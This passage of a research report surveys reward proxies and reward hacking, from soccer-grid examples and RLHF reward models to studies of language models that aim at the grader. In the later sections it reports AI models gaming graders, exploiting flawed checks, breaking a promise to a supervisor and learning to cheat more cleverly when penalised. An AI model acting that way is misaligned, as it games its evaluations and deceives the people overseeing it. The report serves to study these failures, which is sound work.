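The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the analyst does not know the true reward but can say that its angle from the proxy is at most θ. After each policy πᵢ, the analyst checks how much proxy reward the next policy would add for each unit of distance between their occupancy measures. Training stops at the first policy for which

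$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

J₁ is the total proxy reward and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, with the same irrelevant parts removed. While the left side is at least as large as the right, the next policy is no worse under every reward within the angle θ. Once the left side is smaller, the next policy would lower at least one possible true reward.

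In the triangle with a possession reward of 0.2, the gain along the edge is about 9% of the proxy's length, and the sine of the angle is about 20%. The rule stops the player at the edge with 0.88 goals, and without the rule the player would have finished with none. But the rule also stops the player whose possession reward is 0.1, who would otherwise have scored 1.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same trade-off. The rule prevented the decline in every case they tested, but it lost true reward, from about 10% on average in the random environments to about 44% in the cliff environments. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

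An analyst with an inferred reward also has to estimate θ, which measures how far the proxy is from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the learning method and the amount of data, or on expert judgement of the true reward. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a serious difficulty with observed play, because an analyst cannot determine θ from data that fit possession rewards of 0 and 0.05 equally well. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

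### Proxies that nobody can hack

A stopping rule would be unnecessary if improving the proxy could never make the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy with this property *unhackable*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

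One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the opposite.

Giving every room the same reward can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

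Unhackable proxies are possible here because the robot chooses among eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the robot could choose any stochastic policy, a proxy would be unhackable only if it ranked all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards were constant.

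The soccer triangle shows why. If the player can choose only among the three corner policies, a possession reward of 0.05 is unhackable, because scoring at once ranks first on both measures and the other two policies are tied on goals. If the player can also mix policies, even a possession reward of 0.01 is hackable. Moving from 2 steps of possession and 0.300 goals to 3 steps and 0.295 goals raises the proxy from 0.320 to 0.325 but lowers the true reward. Any possession reward above 0, however small, allows some exchange of this kind.

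Considering only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy does not help. Skalse and colleagues show that this set still allows small exchanges in every direction, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues say that this standard is arguably too strict. With a possession reward of 0.01, the best policy in the triangle is still to score at once, so full training would do no harm. The definition also counts pairs of policies that training would probably never encounter, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward like a large one. Training on a hackable proxy may therefore still turn out well, though this isn't guaranteed. Even so, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

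Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser test, closer to what an analyst of match data needs. They start from a base policy, such as the recorded players' behaviour, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. If the untrained player with 0.3 goals is the base policy, a possession reward of 0.05 passes this test and a reward of 0.2 fails it. A designer can also keep the trained policy close to the base policy during training, which is the basis of a later method of correction.

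### Small errors on the data, large losses in play

An inferred reward can have very little error on recorded matches and still be unsafe to maximise. The average error weights each situation by how often the recorded players reached it, but a trained policy's actions can change how often each situation occurs.

Suppose the inferred reward has an average error of 0.01 over the recorded steps, and one kind of situation makes up a thousandth of those steps. The error in that situation could be as large as 10 if the reward were perfect everywhere else. To be sure that it is no more than 0.1, the analyst would need an average error of 0.0001. If a situation never occurs in the data, the average error puts no limit on the error there. For example, the data would not include a player who has kept the ball for 200 steps in front of an open goal, because real players would have shot.

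*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a text-generating system has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward for each answer is a weighted mix of its true acceptability (60%) and a misleading score (40%).

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Misleading score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
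| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks A and B correctly, and they make up 98% of the answers. Over all three answers, its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. Yet a system that maximises the reward always gives answer C. Average acceptability falls from 0.74 before training to 0.4. Always choosing A would have given 0.9, so the regret is 0.5, although the reward would have done well in a test on ordinary answers.

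The reward favours C because of the misleading score, so collecting more of the same data would not change this result. The analyst would need to look at the answers that the reward ranks highest.

### Very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They argue that if the designer fixes such a reward in advance and the agent is capable enough, the result tends to be catastrophic, not just poor performance.

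Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result when a capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

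In the soccer grid experiments, a player that maximised the reward inferred from the possession guess with independent covariance did worse than one that moved at random.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a reward must contain for performance to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{a}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{u}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-u}\right]$$

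V is the safety threshold, and u is the expected result of maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is a capable agent's average chance of success when it tries to bring about the easiest single outcome. When a is small, the designer needs a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

How alarming the theorem is depends on the numbers. With V at 0.5 and u at 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. One choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot of work but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, they suggest, and the list might need millions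 or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group have equal value, but learning one group's value still gives no information about another's. Human preferences have much more structure. In soccer, the single rule that a goal is worth 1 gives the correct value for every possible match. The argument is therefore weak when someone can state the objective briefly, and stronger when the objective is something like running an energy grid well.

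The result also assumes that the agent finds the policy that exactly maximises the proxy, and that nobody updates the reward after the agent starts to learn about its environment. These assumptions limit how directly the result applies to current systems. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed system is not explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether it behaves as if it were.

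They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a reward may contain, some proxy within that limit improves on the uninformed policy, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough. This holds only if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but an analyst cannot use the theorem to tell whether an inferred reward is suitable.

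Other researchers do not appear to have published a reply, but the same three researchers have since proposed different reference points. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they compare an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Performance below that level is harmful, but it can fall short of catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They measure the degree of catastrophe by how far performance falls towards the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. By this standard, a team that replaces a good striker with a player who never shoots has suffered harm but not a catastrophe.

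### When a proxy does no harm

A possession reward in the form of a potential does no harm while the rules and the discount factor stay the same. Karwowski and colleagues remove all shaping terms before they measure the angle between two rewards, so by their measure such a reward is at an angle of 0 from the true reward.

A reward for every step of possession can also be harmless if it is small enough. In the simplified match, the most dangerous opponent is one who never wins the ball. For a discount factor γ and a shot that always goes in, scoring is best against every opponent if

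$$p<\frac{1}{\gamma}-1.$$

The limit is 0.11 for a discount factor of 0.9, 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.001 for 0.999. Robots make many decisions per second, so their designers often need discount factors close to 1, which allow only a very small reward. The bipedal soccer robots described earlier have weights of 0.05 for speed towards the ball and 1,000 for a goal, a ratio of 0.00005. If a robot could move towards the ball at unit speed on every step, this ratio would be within the limit for discount factors up to about 0.99995.

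This limit assumes that the player has a shot that is certain to go in. If the player only ever gets shots with a one-in-ten chance of going in, the limit is ten times lower. The limit also assumes that the player can collect no other reward while keeping the ball. An inferred reward function may reward possession, position and closeness to teammates, and p is then the sum of everything the player receives for a step on which it could have scored and did not.

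## Proxies in rewards learned from human judgements

People can teach a machine a reward by judging behaviour, without performing the task themselves. A judge watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers to a question, and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour or text, and then train a policy to maximise the score. Researchers call this *preference-based reward learning* or, especially for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judges can reject bad behaviour as well as approve good behaviour. The data can therefore include failures, unlike the 141 J1 League attacks, which all ended in goals, but proxies still get into the reward.

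### How a choice becomes a reward

The usual model of choice comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two clips, then

$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{e^{\,r(B)}}{e^{\,r(A)}+e^{\,r(B)}}.$$

If two clips have the same total reward, a judge is equally likely to choose either. If clip B's total is higher by 1, the judge chooses B 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

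Suppose the reward gives u for each step with the ball and v for each goal, and that in every pair of clips the preferred one has one more goal and ten more steps of possession. The totals then differ by v + 10u, and the choices don't determine how much of that difference comes from goals and how much from possession. Training still produces a particular split, because each update changes a weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the clips. If both weights start at zero, the possession weight grows ten times as fast as the goal weight. By the time the totals differ by 3, a goal is worth about 0.03 and a step with the ball about 0.30.

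This division of weight between goals and possession depends on the unit used to measure possession. If the analyst had measured it in spells of ten steps, both weights would have reached 1.5, and a goal would have been worth as much as ten steps with the ball. The rewards learned with the two units predict the judges' choices equally well.

Some pairs could separate possession from scoring, such as a quick goal paired with a long spell of possession without a goal. But if only one pair in 100 is like this, a reward for possession alone still predicts 99% of the choices.

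Short clips can also cause the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe, because the formula attributes a judge's preference to rewards inside the clip even if the judge was thinking about what would happen next.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the method on simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

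Tien and colleagues used each task's true reward in place of human judges. They trained an expert on that reward and made it act at random some or all of the time, which produced runs of very different quality. They compared all 52,326 pairs among 324 runs and labelled the run with more true reward as preferred. They then trained a network to learn a reward from these labels, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

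In the next table, the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
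| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The reward models correctly predicted more than 90% of held-out comparisons, but the policies trained on them did badly. In each task, the failing policy received a higher total learned reward than the successful one, so weak policy training does not explain the failure.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. In the training runs, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning took the robot far beyond the speeds in those runs, so even a small weight produced a large reward. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification calls this an extremal effect. A small reward for possession can similarly grow large when a player collects it for hundreds of steps.

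The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a *signed* distance, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, predicted success about as well as the ordinary distance. The learned reward was higher for passing the mouth than for reaching it. The Itch Scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in a circle.

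Training on more comparisons did not reliably improve the resulting policy. As the number of Reacher comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, however, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3% with more comparisons. In Half Cheetah, a task in which a simulated animal runs, the reward learned from the most data correctly ranked the expert above the new policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

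### Irrelevant features, noise and missing information

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the joints apply, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant features a few at a time, the robot's performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the misleading signed distance belongs to a feature that the true reward uses. An analyst who knows exactly which quantities matter can therefore still get a proxy by combining them wrongly.

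Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. Some chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, some gave slightly less weight to earlier parts of a run, some skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The policies performed far worse, though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the judges who chose at random and those who skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect judges.

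The result for the random judges is especially worrying because they behave exactly as the formula assumes. They mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. In Feeding, under a distance measure that ignores shaping, the reward learned from their choices was closer to the true reward on the training runs than the reward learned from perfect choices was (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.164 against 0.130).

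Missing information was even more harmful. When the reward model for Feeding had all the relevant information, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. This is higher than the 60.3% in the first table, probably because the reward network was larger. When the reward model's input left out the food, the success rate fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so that input contained enough information to feed someone but not enough for the reward model to learn the correct reward.

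Itch Scratching was difficult even without these problems. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to infer this, perfect labels and no irrelevant features, but the robot still failed. It improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened. A soccer analyst may likewise do better to record goals as a feature than to have a network infer them from the ball's coordinates.

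Two attempted repairs failed as well. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training runs made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour and retrained both networks, but true performance remained poor after 50 rounds. These experiments used small networks and artificial judges, so the failure rates do not apply to other systems, but they show that a learned reward can lead to poor true performance even when the judges are perfect and test accuracy is high.

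### Choosing what to compare

If standard comparisons leave a proxy in place, an analyst can look for more informative ones. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to test this. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. Agents in the training runs usually stop at the goal, so still water accompanies success, although the water becomes still wherever the agent stops. In the other three tasks, the goal has a particular place or colour in 90% of the training games but not in the test games.

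Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of runs. It works in a loop:

1. The reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and the method picks the run whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most.
2. A judge compares this run with runs already on the list until its place is clear. Ties are allowed.
3. The method derives a preference between the new run and every other run on the list, then retrains the reward model.

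Ranking saves the judge a lot of work. If the judge makes no mistakes, 100 runs can be sorted with at most 573 comparisons, and the sorted list gives an answer for all 4,950 pairs. But one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and so produce many wrong preferences. Chen and colleagues kept noise fairly low and list the method's sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

The table gives the average true reward over five training runs, with the standard deviation. Both methods used the same number of comparisons.

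| Task | What usually accompanies success | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava with a moving goal | The goal's usual place | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
| Fetching a key | The key's usual colour | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
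| Going to a door | The door's usual wall | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

IMPEC roughly doubled the average in both lava tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, the averages depend mainly on how often a training run settles on the wrong feature, which explains the standard method's large spread. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, with p-values of up to 0.1. IMPEC made little difference in the task of fetching a key, and every method did badly at finding the door.

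Better selection is also limited because IMPEC chooses among runs that already exist. If the water is motionless in every successful run and in no failed one, no ranking of those runs can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Long, tidy and agreeable answers

Length can be a proxy in rewards for language models, as possession is in soccer, because the answers judges prefer are often the longer ones. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.005 for each word. If the answers compared in the training data differ by at most 200 words, the difference in length is worth at most 1 point, so the reward model always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in that data. But a wrong answer of 1,000 words scores 5, while a correct one of 500 words scores 4.5. A system can therefore raise its score by writing longer answers, even if it can't get more of them right.

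Length differs helpfully from possession because a long answer can still be correct, whereas a player who keeps the ball forever cannot score. The system may therefore pad its good answers without making them wrong.

A reward for formatting is closer to a reward for position. An answer can have headings and bullet points whatever its content, just as a player can stand near the goal without the ball. The reward probably stops growing once an answer is fully formatted, but formatting can still determine which of two answers a judge prefers when the judge cannot easily check the facts.

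Agreeing with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*, matters most when the user is wrong. If agreeing is worth 1 point and being correct is worth 2, the system should still correct the user. But if the judges often couldn't tell which answers were correct, the reward model may have learned to give correctness only 0.5 points, in which case agreeing scores higher.

A reward model can also learn to favour agreement because the judges do. A judge who likes to hear their own opinion repeated may prefer an agreeable answer even when shown the correct one. The reward model then predicts the judge's preferences accurately, and more comparisons from the same judge will reinforce the error. An analyst can correct an accidental association between length and reward by having judges compare long and short answers of equal quality, but only if the judges don't favour length themselves.

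Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 what happens when a language model optimises an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been slow and costly, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

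One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the change in true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones (the square root of a standard measure of difference between distributions). The initial gain depends on α, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The peak was higher with larger reward models and more comparison data. Because the true judge was a network, the experiment could not show errors that come from human judges, such as a preference for answers that agree with them.

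### A proxy in the policy instead of the reward

A policy can learn a proxy even when the reward is correct. If the true objective and some other quantity always occur together in training, a policy that pursues either one gets the same reward. A well-known example is a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a related effect in a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but each action also had a trait that correlated with quality. During training, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The results matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with success.

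For example, suppose a language model gives four kinds of answer with the following frequencies, and training rewards only correctness until every answer is correct.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 40% | 80% |
| Correct and short | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong and long | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong and short | 40% | 0% |

The share of long answers rises from 50% to 80%, although length itself is never rewarded. It then stops rising because long and short correct answers receive the same reward. If length were also rewarded, the share would keep rising towards 100%. An analyst who finds long answers after training therefore can't conclude that the reward model favours length.

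The two faults need different repairs. If the reward gives points for possession, an analyst can find this by comparing the rewards given to clips with and without a goal, and can then correct the reward. If the reward is for goals alone but the policy has learned to chase the ball, the reward is already correct, and the analyst has to change the training games so that chasing the ball no longer reliably leads to goals.

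### Models that aim at the grader

In every training task, reward comes with a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that evaluates the model's output. A language model that can detect that it is in training could learn to work out what the grader checks and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so developers can't tell them apart by observation alone.

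The same identifiability problem arises here, with the grader's preferences as the proxy instead of possession. Højmark and colleagues address it by changing what the model believes. They train one copy of a model on synthetic documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to the grader.

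Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. The documents must also describe someone whose preference differs from the grader's, because in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that others shared it.

The size of the effect is a difference in log-odds:

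$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a feature, such as double quotation marks, when it believes the grader likes the feature and the other party dislikes it, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for each version. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model did too.

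They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training. The difference changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

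Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. The largest change therefore came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty, which made the model keep its promise. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern.

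Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the results. They could not rule out every difference between the sets of documents as a cause. The checkpoints were unfinished models without safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on another developer's model and did not find the effect. The model, Olmo 3, is open and has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Training of this kind therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and the amount or variety of training may matter.

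### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Engineers usually try to remove a proxy by varying the training. If the coin is sometimes on the left, running to the right no longer reliably earns reward. This may strengthen reward-seeking, because trying to satisfy the grader works in every environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that pursuing it avoids unnecessary reasoning about how to reach some other end.

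In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. This leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

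Suppose a model starts out using a trick specific to each environment a million times as often as it reasons about the grader. Both strategies earn the same reward, and each update in an environment doubles the weight of both that environment's trick and reasoning about the grader. After 25 updates in a single environment, the ratio is still a million to one.

If the 25 updates are spread over ten environments, every update doubles the weight of reasoning about the grader, because that reasoning works in all of them, but each trick's weight doubles only 2.5 times on average. Reasoning about the grader therefore gains on each trick by a factor of about six million and overtakes it. This calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. If little carries over, varied environments give reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

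Models already on the market cheat at very different rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. The benchmark measures how often AI agents exploit a flawed check instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%.

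Low cheating rates benefit users, but they don't show what objective a model pursues, because a reward-seeking model will also avoid cheating if it predicts that the grader will notice. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, argues in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores. According to the summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

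## Testing whether an inferred reward is a proxy

The easiest tests for a proxy use only the inferred reward, but the most informative ones require training a new player. A good fit to recorded matches is weak evidence that the reward is not a proxy, because a reward can predict ordinary passes well and still give goals the wrong value.

### Reading the reward

If the reward is a table, as in the grid game, the analyst can average its entries by who has the ball, by the player's distance from goal and by whether somebody scores. A high average for having the ball when nobody scores suggests that the reward is a proxy, but doesn't prove it, because shaping can raise or lower these averages without changing the best play. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) deals with this by replacing a reward with a simpler equivalent one before anyone reads it.

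The analyst can also compare two stretches of play with the same starting state, final state and length. Shaping adds the same total to both. With the harmless possession term described earlier, keeping the ball for three steps gives A −0.08 − 0.072 − 0.065, or about −0.22. Losing it on the first step, leaving it with B on the second and winning it back on the third gives −1.52 + 0.07 + 1.23, which is also about −0.22. If A instead gets 0.8 for each step that it starts with the ball and −0.8 for each step that B does, the totals are 2.17 and −0.57, a difference that shaping cannot produce.

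If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst can remove one feature at a time. Setting the weight on possession to zero and ranking the recorded attacks again shows how much the ranking depended on possession. Refitting the remaining weights shows whether the reward can fit the data as well without it. If goals and possession always rise together in the data, removing either one and refitting gives an equally good fit, and the analyst needs different data to tell which one the players were pursuing.

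A possession reward may also come from the analyst's prior. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing how well a method tolerates bad prior knowledge by giving it a misleading signal. In the grid game, the analyst could start from a prior that penalises possession. If the inferred reward for possession also becomes negative, it came from the prior.

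Rewards learned by neural networks are harder to interpret. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used heat maps to show which parts of a picture affected a network's reward, then made pictures by hand to check what the heat maps suggested. In one test, an agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block in one of two corners of a small grid. The network's learned reward depended on whether a goal block was visible anywhere after the move. It was nearly 1 when the picture contained no goal block, and nearly 0 when the agent had covered one goal block but another was still visible.

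In a version of the game with goals in both corners, this faulty reward gave badly wrong values, but policies trained on it earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward itself. Michaud and colleagues point out that the faulty reward would fail if the game contained an object that removed the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the network relied on the score display. Hiding the score made the network's rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still averaged 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. A soccer network trained on television pictures could also learn to rely on the scoreboard.

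Michaud and colleagues conclude that inspecting a reward function can show what it responds to but not how a policy trained on it will behave. Rescaling a reward does not affect the best play, but swapping the rewards of the two best states can change the best play a great deal while barely changing the reward values.

An inferred reward can also identify a strategy without revealing the final objective. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) inferred rewards from 36 simulated battles in which one side assaulted, flanked or fell back. They could identify the strategies from the rewards, but the goal in every battle was to win.

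An analyst can check a method of inspecting rewards by trying it on a reward whose contents are already known. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models, reconstructing rewards from how training changed a model's behaviour and comparing them with five known reward models. The paper also uses the method to look for reward hacking.

### Distance from a reference reward

In a simulated game, the analyst may have a reference reward, such as one for goals alone, to compare with the inferred reward. Subtracting one reward table from the other is a poor way to do this, because two very small rewards can be almost equal numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*).

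Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a better measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes any shaping by adjusting the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states.

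Suppose there are only two equally likely states, one where player A has the ball and one where B does. The harmless possession term gives A 1.52 for winning the ball. It averages −0.8 over moves that start with A in possession, 0.8 over those that start with B in possession, and 0 overall. The adjusted reward for winning the ball is therefore 1.52 − 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the adjusted rewards for the other three possible moves are also 0. The adjustment does not remove a plain reward of 0.8 for each step that A starts with the ball and −0.8 for each step that B does. That reward becomes 0.72 for each step that A ends with the ball and −0.72 for each step that B does.

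EPIC then samples moves from a *coverage distribution* chosen by the analyst and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using one reward in place of the other is at most a constant times this distance, even under new rules. The constant depends on how well the sampled moves cover the moves that the best policies make. If the analyst samples every combination of state, action and next state equally often, part of the constant can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the grid game with A's six actions, this product is 3.84 million, so the guarantee may be too loose to use.

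They also measured distances in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. The next table gives each reward's distance from the true reward on three kinds of play, then the true return of policies trained on that reward. Returns closer to 0 are better.

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | Return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
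| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
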